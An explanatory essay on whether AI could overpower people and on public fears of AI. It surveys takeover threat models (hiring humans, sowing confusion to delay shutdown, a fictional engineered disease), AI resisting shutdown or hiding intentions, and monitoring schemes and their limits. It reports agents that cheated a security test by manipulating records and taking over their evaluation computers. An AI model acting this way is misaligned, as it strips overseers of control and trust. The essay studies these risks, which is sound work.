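In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky did not assume superintelligence. He argued that AI systems only as capable as people would threaten civilisation if there were enough of them and they worked together against humanity. His argument relies most on copying, because his estimate of several hundred million copies makes such numbers plausible. It also assumes that the copies would co-operate, which copies do not do automatically.

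Karnofsky answered the objection that software has no body by arguing that AI systems could earn money, hire people, win human allies and get control of equipment. They could then set up a site with its own servers that police or soldiers could not easily capture. He expected some warning signs but doubted they would be enough. He noted that people in revolutions can quickly start fighting once they see a chance to succeed together.

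Bengio and colleagues also consider a rogue AI that still needs human labour because robots are not good enough. It could pay people or companies to do tasks, secretly influence leaders and the public, or hack critical infrastructure. They point out that the head of an organisation could already do the whole job remotely. They argue that an AI that can be copied and can communicate quickly might need only an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation to become dangerous.

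An AI could make a shutdown harder by exploiting disagreements among people. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes a lecture in which Christiano described this. If a government took drastic action against an AI, people in the street might not know whether the problem was the AI itself or a government or technology company abusing AI. The AI would only need to persuade enough people to delay a decision.

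Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the most pessimistic argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They rely most on speed and quality of thought. They estimate that a machine could think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, which would give it about 27 years of thinking per day. They do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win. They compare the situation to a beginner playing a strong chess program, who cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win.

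Their book includes a story about how this might happen, in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and works through people because it still needs them to run the world's factories. It later releases an engineered disease that makes people depend on it for treatment.

The chess comparison is fair when both sides start with similar pieces. Strong programs can beat good amateurs even without a queen, but no program could win with only a king against a beginner who knows how to checkmate with two rooks. A newly built AI starts without an army, land or factories, so much depends on how many of these it can get before anyone notices. Thinking faster would help it plan, but it would still have to wait for deliveries, laboratory results and the people it hired.

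### What would it take to kill everyone?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction, the most extreme form of defeat. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario could show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

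People are hard to wipe out because they are numerous, adaptable and spread over the planet. The researchers judged that even an AI able to launch every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and an AI would have to find and kill them to cause extinction. An AI might make the Earth uninhabitable by releasing gases that trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, but producing enough of them would take a large industrial effort that people could notice and stop.

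The researchers could not rule out extinction by disease or climate change. But they concluded that an AI would need to intend to cause extinction, control important physical systems, get people's help without being discovered, and keep running with no people left to maintain it. The last requirement would be especially hard to meet while computers depend on human-run power stations and chip factories.

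These results are more informative about extinction than about takeover, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. A disease that left 800,000 survivors would still be a catastrophe. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep many people alive while it took control of governments and armies. The time needed to build weapons or factories matters for both extinction and takeover, because it gives people a chance to respond.

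### Why would an AI turn against people?

Because the advantages concern power and not goals, writers who predict a conflict need a separate argument, and they have offered several.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so they cannot choose exactly what the systems will want. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to please people might come to want something that merely resembled their happiness during training.

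Bengio and colleagues point out that some goals help with almost any other goal. An AI trying to cure a disease or win at chess is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, controls more resources and knows more about its surroundings. It might therefore resist being switched off, even if it had no hatred of people. It could hide its intentions until it was strong enough to overpower them. But if it learned that a new version was about to replace it, it might act early, even if it wasn't sure it would succeed.

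According to the paper, such an AI might not keep a deal with people, because deals last when each side could badly hurt the other, as two countries with nuclear weapons can. If one side later finds a way to win safely, it loses its reason to keep the agreement. Bengio and colleagues compare AI with an invasive species, because developers design AI systems to do the things that people do. This argument about power would not apply to an AI that cared about people for their own sake, so it depends on developers failing to build one.

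*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection applies to AI systems, without assuming that any particular developer fails. Natural selection needs only variety, some similarity between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems have all three, since companies adapt models to many uses, copy or build on earlier versions, and drop the ones that do badly. Hendrycks imagines an AI instructed "don't break the law" competing with one instructed "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more ways to make money, so over time it may win more customers.

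Copying and rapid change could make this selection very fast. If 1% of AI systems are less scrupulous, and in each generation they spread 10% more than the others, they will make up half of the population after about 48 generations. That would take 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years, but 12 years with a new generation of models every three months.

However, people choose which models to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and breeders have made dogs gentler than wolves. Hendrycks replies that customers can judge AI systems only by what they see, so they may favour systems that merely appear useful. He accepts that there are commercial reasons to make AI safe, but thinks the demand for performance has outweighed them. The argument is therefore strongest where harm is hard to detect or falls on someone other than the customer.

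### Christiano's warning

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the start of the lectures. By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he expects the real figure to be lower because they will not go that fast.

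He expects a conflict because of what training rewards, not because AI thinks fast or never sleeps. Developers train models by giving them tasks and grading the results, which can teach the models to prioritise high scores over what people intended. Models then cheat, and penalising the cheating sometimes only teaches them to hide it better.

Christiano's main example is an incident at OpenAI earlier in 2026, in which AI agents tried to get a good score on a security test by cheating. According to Infobae, they manipulated records and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They ended up in control of the computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks an attempted takeover would follow nearly the same path. An agent with a hard enough task may find that the best way to get a high score is to control the grading, and it can keep that control only if nobody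 takes it back.

In *The loss of control of AI*, the computer scientist Michael Cohen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Agents trained to maximise their long-term reward have an incentive to take complete control of that reward if they can, which means blocking human control. Cohen describes several ways to remove the incentive, such as having the agent imitate people or pursue only near-term reward. They all appear to make the agent less capable, so a company that used them could fall behind one that did not.

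The agents in the OpenAI incident did not try to take over anything beyond their test. In his summary of the lectures, Wiblin acknowledges two missing steps: seeing people as obstacles and wanting full control. The blogger thezvi, who shares many of Christiano's worries, lists ways a similar incident could end better. An AI might get its reward and lose interest, decide further action was too risky, or do something that people noticed in time.

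Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that AI wiping out humanity is "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction, and about as worrying as an alien invasion. But a fear that comes from science fiction can still be justified, and AI agents, unlike aliens, have already broken into company computers. The incidents are good evidence that training on scores can produce agents that break rules and enter other systems, but much weaker evidence that agents would go on to seize control of a country.

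Christiano includes speed and numbers among the reasons a takeover might succeed. According to BetaKit, he thinks that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He told Patel (2026), in *We could be 12 months away from AIs*, that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, and that the risk of takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

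In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. AI's performance in mathematics and computer science and reports about the pace of progress at Anthropic changed his mind about how quickly this could happen. Both are evidence about AI's power, but neither shows that models have become more likely to turn against people. Christiano says he has no quantitative model and that any number is a personal opinion.

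### Who could stop it?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that powerful AI will leave people plenty of ways to keep control. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. People are much more powerful than their ancestors because of their tools and institutions, although their brains are no better. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to increase people's power in the same way, and they doubt that it will greatly outperform trained people at predicting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

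They also expect AI to spread slowly. A hospital or a power company will not hand over an important job to a system until it has proved itself in less risky ones, and the organization can limit the system's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan compared AI's likely effects to those of electricity and said they would take decades because so many things have to go right first. He still called the threat to humanity a valid thing to worry about.

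The argument works well for changes that need customers, regulators and staff to agree, but a hostile AI would not wait for their approval. AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt their own products, which is where Christiano's worry starts. OpenAI's newest models easily took over AISI's hardened test network, which suggests that access limits may not hold against the strongest systems, at least when nobody is watching them.

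People could also use AI to defend themselves. In 2023, Redwood Research tested a simple version of this by having GPT-4 write programs and try to hide flaws in some of them, while the weaker but more trusted GPT-3.5 picked out the most suspicious for human review. Bengio and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, so that people could block actions whose probability of harm exceeded a chosen limit.

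The large numbers that make agents useful would also make it hard to set a limit on the risk of each action. Suppose a guard estimates risk perfectly and allows any action with less than a one in a million chance of serious harm. If one agent takes 10,000 actions a day, the expected number of serious harms could be as high as one every 100 days. With 1,000 such agents, it could reach ten a day. The limit would have to become stricter as the number of agents grew, which would block more useful work.

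AI systems from different companies might also hold each other back. Sotala imagined groups of digital minds keeping each other in check until something such as a hardware breakthrough upset the balance. Karnofsky took little comfort in this, because such a balance would not protect people if the systems sided with one another. Models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes, so a system monitoring other AIs may miss the same problems that another monitor missed.

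### Are governments and companies already superhuman?

In a 2010 paper that Sotala discusses, Bach argued that companies, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On this view, AI would strengthen such organisations but not create a new kind of power.

Sotala replied that organisations have only some of the advantages of a digital mind. Hiring more people lets them do more things at once but does not speed up work that must be done step by step. Peer review can correct individual mistakes, but groups add errors of their own, such as accepting a bad idea because everyone else seems to agree. Large organisations also become less efficient as they grow, and small groups inside them can use the organisation for their own purposes.

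Some of these weaknesses also affect AI agents. Teams of agents lose time messaging each other and pick up each other's bad habits. The difference in speed remains, but an organisation can reduce it by using AI itself. A government with thousands of AI agents, an army, a police force and control of the electricity supply would be a much harder opponent than the individuals in most comparisons of people and machines. It would be weaker if it relied on the same models it had to defend against.

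### Losing control without a fight

People could also hand power to AI a little at a time, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Even if every system did what its owner asked and none planned a takeover, people as a whole could lose influence over the economy, politics and culture.

The argument starts from why institutions serve people. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed people. A company needs workers, who can quit, a government needs taxpayers and officials, and an army needs soldiers, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work, collects the taxes and fights the wars, people lose this bargaining power. They could keep the right to vote, but those in charge would have less to fear from ignoring them.

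AI's low cost and speed drive this process. Hendrycks describes how a company might begin by checking everything its AI produces. After months without an error, it drops the checks to save money, and later it gives the AI vague goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. If an AI makes 5,000 decisions a day and a manager can review 50, a company that checked them all would need 100 managers, and a competitor that checked none could charge less. Because the AI works around the clock, some of those decisions will also come at night, which adds to the pressure to stop checking.

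Oil-rich states offer a rough test of the idea that governments listen to people because they need them. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work and taxes. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross reported, from data on 113 countries, that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when citizens lose some bargaining power. But even oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if a government needed nobody.

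People would still own the companies and write the laws, and AI advisers could help them understand decisions that are now too complicated for most voters. But any country that slowed down would be at a disadvantage if the others did not. Hendrycks adds that AI systems built into power grids, financial systems and people's private lives would be hard to remove because switching them off would cause so much damage.

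Kulveit and colleagues argue that changes in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another. Companies that made more of their money without workers could spend some of it lobbying for favourable laws, and AI could produce more of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want. They recommend measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of national income that goes to human labour, so that governments could act before that influence became too small to use.

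## Do these advantages explain what people fear?

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers developed most of the arguments about lost jobs and lost control. Many other people share the worry about jobs, but few mention an AI takeover unless asked.

### What worries people most

In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States for Anthropic (2026). Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss was the most common concern, at 64%. Becoming unable to think without AI worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each worried more people than AI "going rogue" did.

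Job loss was the top fear in every state and among both Democrats and Republicans. The share of people worried about it ranged from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, and was nearly 10 percentage points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among people who had not gone beyond high school.

Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. If AI's abilities were frightening in themselves, daily users should be the most afraid. But people who like a technology tend to adopt it early, so the gap may come less from using AI than from who chooses to use it.

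The 64% includes mild worry, because Anthropic counted anyone who chose at least "somewhat worried", the second of five points on the scale. Anthropic sells AI and chose the list of harms. YouGov weighted the answers to match the census, but an online panel misses people who are not on the internet.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used a different method. For a week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude then sorted their answers into categories. The most common worry, raised by 26.7%, was unreliability, such as invented facts and citations. Jobs and the economy came second at 22.3%, and loss of human autonomy third at 21.9%. Only 6.7% mentioned uncontrollable AI or human extinction. Worry about jobs was the best predictor of a negative view of AI overall.

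These people already found Claude useful enough to keep using it. The interviewer asked about their hopes and then about developments that would go against those hopes, which may have drawn out some concerns more than others. Some people may also have softened their criticism because they were talking to the product.

| Fear | Americans worried, from a list | Claude users who raised it | Advantages that could add to it |
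|---|---|---|---|
| Losing jobs | 64% | 22% | Cheap copies, speed, no need for sleep |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 56% | 16% | Constant availability |
| Misinformation | 52% | 14% | Speed and copying |
| Unreliable answers | No figure | 27% | Mainly a weakness, though copies repeat it |
| AI out of human control | Below criminal use, surveillance and terrorism | 7% | Speed, copying and connection |

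The two columns of figures are not comparable, because people reading a list can tick a harm they would not have thought of, whereas people in an interview mention only what comes to mind. The difference can be very large for extinction. When YouGov asked Americans directly in June 2025, 43% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

Other polls found widespread worry. In August 2025, 71% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. That October, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, and 5% wanted it as soon as possible. The charity has as much interest in finding worry as an AI company has in finding little of it. All of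 these polls came before the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems, so fear of losing control may have grown since.

### Robots that outperform people

Surveys show what people worry about but not what causes the worry. To find the cause, researchers need to change one thing about a machine and compare people's reactions.

Psychologists who study hostility between groups distinguish realistic threats, which endanger a group's jobs, safety or resources, from identity threats, which endanger its sense of being special. Someone who expects a robot to take their job feels a realistic threat, while someone who thinks a robot painter makes human art less meaningful feels an identity threat.

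Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested whether highly capable robots provoke either kind. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with a robot. Half saw Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that closely resembles the engineer who built it. The other half saw NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. Some films claimed that the new robots could beat people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while others claimed only that the robots could do these things. Viewers then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements about robots in general.

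| Film | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms people | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Android, no comparison with people | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| NAO that outperforms people | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| NAO, no comparison with people | 4.49 | 3.74 |

The claim that robots outperform people raised both kinds of threat, but only when the robot looked very human. With NAO, which looks less human, the differences were small and could easily be due to chance. Support for government spending on robotics followed the same pattern, and the claim lowered it from 5.94 to 5.12 out of 10 among people who saw the android. Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected a robot's ability to matter by itself, but found that it did not.

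This may be because a robot that is plainly a machine seems like a tool under human control. If so, a chatbot without a face should not be very threatening, however clever it is. But chatbots write like people, and the experiment did not test human-like language. It also did not compare capable robots with incapable ones, because every viewer heard that robots could play tennis and chess.

### Losing to a machine

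People may react differently when a machine beats them personally. In *Head and Heart*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Würzburg, Grundke (2023) had 104 students solve 40 word puzzles over a video call alongside a NAO robot. Either the student or the robot would get priority in a raffle for €25, depending on which contributed more. Half the students got fake feedback that the robot had supplied 80% of the solutions, and the other half got fake feedback that they had supplied 80% themselves.

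Afterwards the students rated statements such as the prediction that the robot would soon have higher status at work than they would. The average rating was 3.64 out of 7 among students who thought they had lost and 2.56 among those who thought they had won. Grundke then repeated the experiment online with 589 people and an AI that had no body. The gap was smaller but still clear, at 2.96 against 2.39.

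NAO's supposed superiority made no difference in the film experiment, but here losing to NAO raised people's sense of threat by more than a point. This is probably because these students had lost to the robot themselves, whereas the film made a general claim about robots and people. The questions were also about a person's own standing at work rather than humanity's. Even the losers' averages were below the middle of the scale, so on the whole they did not think the machine would overtake them.

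People who felt threatened by the machine were more willing to work with it, although Grundke had expected them to avoid it. In the online experiment, people who thought the AI had outdone them scored 4.79 for willingness, against 4.12 for the others. The abilities that let an AI threaten someone's standing also make it worth using, and how useful people found the AI predicted their willingness much better than how threatened they felt.

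Anthropic's survey also found that the better people thought AI was at a task, the more readily they accepted its help with that task in their own job, though they did not become keen on it. About three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research, but nearly half still wanted no AI involved when they did research themselves. People in Grundke's experiments risked only a place in a raffle, which makes it easier to welcome a capable machine as a colleague.

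### Reading about robots at work

In *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors*, Yam, Tang and colleagues studied people's fear of losing their own jobs. They asked students in Singapore to recruit a working parent, and 343 parents with an average age of 51 took part. Each read one of three articles. The first described cleaning robots that would soon start work around Singapore and a robot that helped airport shoppers choose wine. The second described a robot dog sold for entertainment. The third was about Singapore's work culture.

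The parents who read about robots at work scored 3.64 for job insecurity on a five-point scale, compared with 3.12 in each of the other groups. Participants then chose which of five online services, including music, dating and careers, interested them most. In the group that read about robots, 36 people chose careers, against 19 in each of the others.

The article that worried people did not claim that the robots were better than human cleaners or mention that they could work without rest. The article about the robot dog highly praised its technology but had no effect on job insecurity. This suggests people were reacting to the news that employers were using robots rather than to how impressive the robots were. The comparison is imperfect because the second article also described a robot dog collapsing during a demonstration.

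Yam and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. Across 185 American metropolitan areas, people in areas where industry used more robots searched more for job websites, although unemployment there was no higher. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may search for jobs for many reasons.

They also surveyed 118 engineers at an Indian car manufacturer three times a day for ten working days. On days when robots did more of the engineers' work, they felt less secure in their jobs, and this insecurity was associated with burnout and rudeness to colleagues. Overall, though, the engineers reported slightly less burnout on days with more robot help. Like Grundke's participants, they seem to have found the machines both useful and worrying.

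### Fear that AI will fall short

Dong, Conway and colleagues argue in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (*American Psychologist*, January 2026) that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human qualities the job needs. This is nearly the opposite of the explanation tested in the studies discussed so far, that people fear machines for being too good.

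The study surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should be. They then rated how far AI could ever have each trait, and finally how afraid they were of AI in each job.

The researchers used these ratings to count how many of the eight requirements each person thought AI could meet in each job. Suppose someone thinks that a judge needs 90 for fairness and 40 for warmth, and that AI could reach 70 for fairness and 50 for warmth. For this person, AI meets only the warmth requirement. The model predicts that the more requirements AI meets, the less people fear it in that job.

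The prediction held, but the effect on any one person was tiny. Each additional requirement that was met went with about one point less fear out of 100, and the number of requirements met explained only 0.4% of the variation between individual answers. It explained 40% of the variation in averages across countries and jobs, partly because averaging removes the many personal differences that the model ignores. Another reason is that people everywhere fear AI in some jobs more than in others, and the figure fell to about 15% when the researchers allowed for that.

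How capable people thought AI could become predicted their fear only when the researchers also took into account what the job required. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear simply rises with a machine's abilities. It makes more sense if people ask whether a machine suits a role. For example, a machine that never tires would not be a better judge than a human if it could not be fair.

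However, the relationship did not run in the expected direction in China, Japan and Turkey, the three countries with the least fear. The model also greatly underestimated fear of AI judges, which ranked first or second among the six jobs in every country. Some of that fear may come from the power judges have over people's lives, which the eight traits do not capture.

Dong and colleagues did not measure worry about job loss, so they cannot tell whether the mismatch matters more than the prospect of unemployment. Their list of traits also left out speed, stamina, copying and connection to other systems. The survey therefore gives another explanation for fear of AI in particular roles, but it does not directly test whether these advantages contribute to that fear.

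### Distrust of companies and the influence of the media

People's fears also depend on who will use AI's advantages. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI develops, the lowest share for any institution listed. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%. When asked what would best make AI serve humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth.

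Low trust helps explain why misuse worries people more than AI acting by itself. Someone who distrusts companies and governments can fear cheap, fast copies of a model without believing that the model wants anything. A thousand agents watching security cameras all night for a secret police force are alarming even if they obey every order. Distrust also persists among people who like AI. Those who used it every day at work and at home trusted the companies more than average, but 74% of them wanted government involvement, compared with 71% of the public.

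News coverage can quickly change some opinions about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons. Afterwards the readers saw AI's effect on society as more negative and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was very strong.

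Participants' views on whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts did not change. The results on loss of control were too uncertain to show whether the articles had any effect. Participants were surveyed minutes after reading, so the study cannot show how long the changes lasted. The results suggest that a few alarming articles change general impressions of AI more easily than beliefs about AI and work. Yam and colleagues did raise job insecurity with a single article, but they asked parents about their own jobs, and their article described robots already on the way.

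Another 718 people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, in either human-like or technical wording. One version described how models "think", for example, and the other described the "mechanisms" behind them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. At least in a single reading, the content mattered more than the human-like wording that critics often blame for exaggerated fears.

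### How Hinton changed his mind

Some experts have been more explicit than the public about which advantages alarm them. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 at 75. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with people. He had long assumed computer models were less powerful than the brain.

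Two comparisons between AI models and people changed Geoffrey Hinton's view. Models know far more than any one person despite having far fewer connections than a brain, and copies of a model can share what they learn, while people have to teach one another. He added that a digital mind can outlive its hardware, and said people had worked out how to make immortal beings, "but it's not for us".

These advantages convinced Hinton that machines could surpass people, but his fear of losing control also rested on an argument about goals. He worried that someone would let AI systems set their own subgoals, and that the systems would then seek control and manipulate people into giving it to them. This argument would apply even to a single machine that had never been copied.

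Hinton remains at least as worried. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that he said at that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected and nobody knew how to keep it under control.

Other advantages have alarmed other people. Elon Musk argues for brain implants because he worries that people communicate too slowly to keep up with AI. Paul Christiano raised his estimate of the danger after AI's rapid progress in mathematics. But people who know about the advantages are not always alarmed. In a Pew Research Center study published in April 2025, 56% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of the AI experts Pew surveyed. The experts may understand AI's limits better, or they may be less exposed to the consequences, since many of them earn their living from AI.

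### The same qualities are also welcome

Many people find it a relief that a machine never sleeps. An American academic told Anthropic's interviewer that Claude was like a knowledgeable colleague who is "never bored or tired" and "available 24/7". A student in India, whose professor teaches 60 people and takes few questions, can ask Claude anything at two in the morning. An office worker in Argentina uses it at three in the morning, when no psychologist is available, to get through the wait for medication to take effect.

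An AI's availability can also make it harder to stop using it. When a friendship became strained, one South Korean user talked to Claude instead of the friend, lost the friend, and later called this a stupid choice. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. Availability leads to both the benefit and the fear, so a developer cannot easily remove one and keep the other.

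In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) sorted posts from two Reddit forums, one about AI's dangers and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Nearly 40% of the categorised posts were about difficulty controlling one's own chatbot use or recovering from it, and about 12% were about AI escaping control or threatening humanity. The posts that expressed the most fear, however, were about loss of autonomy, loss of control and technical risks. The percentages describe only these two forums, one of which exists to discuss addiction.

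Fear of depending on AI does not seem to come mainly from already depending on it. In Anthropic's survey, about a fifth of the people with this fear would be significantly disrupted if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those without it.

Speed has a similar double effect. Half of the people Anthropic interviewed mentioned saving time, and an engineer in Japan could go home earlier. But 18% described losing these gains, either because they had to check the AI's work or because others began to expect more from them. A freelance programmer in France had no more free time than before and had to "run faster and faster to stay in place". Whether a faster tool gives people more leisure or more pressure depends largely on whether they get to keep the time it saves.

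### An experiment on sleep and connection

None of these experiments tested whether people fear AI because it never sleeps or because it connects directly to other systems. Yam and colleagues mention a bricklaying robot that works six times as fast as a builder and takes no breaks, but only as an example of why people might worry. In Yogeeswaran and colleagues' films, ability meant winning at tasks such as tennis and chess. Grundke's machine won by solving more puzzles in the same time.

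A better test would describe an AI system about to join the participant's own workplace and vary only two details. The system would work either around the clock or only during office hours. It would either connect to the company's email, accounts and other software or see only the files a person gave it. Each participant would read one of the four versions.

All four versions would need to give the system the same accuracy, cost and owner. Otherwise, participants might assume that a system that works all night is also cheaper, and the researchers would be measuring fear of low prices. Participants would separately rate their fears of losing their job, of people becoming less special and of AI escaping control, because sleeplessness might add to the first fear and connection to the third. A fifth version, with a team of people covering all 24 hours in shifts, would show whether participants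 were reacting to the hours or to the machine.

The study would also have to be large enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, a common rule is

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In the experiment in Singapore, d was about 0.37 between the two robot articles, which calls for about 117 people per group, and the researchers had about 114. A single detail such as working hours would probably matter less. If d were 0.2, each group would need 400 people. Half of the participants would read about each setting, so 800 people across the four main versions would be enough to test both details. Finding out whether a sleepless and connected AI was more frightening than the two effects added together would take about 3,200, if the extra effect were also 0.2.

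People may react differently to having an AI colleague than to reading about one. A company with many offices could study this by letting its AI agents work through the night in some offices and switching them off at six in the evening in others. After a few months, it could compare how secure the staff felt and how many had started looking for other jobs.
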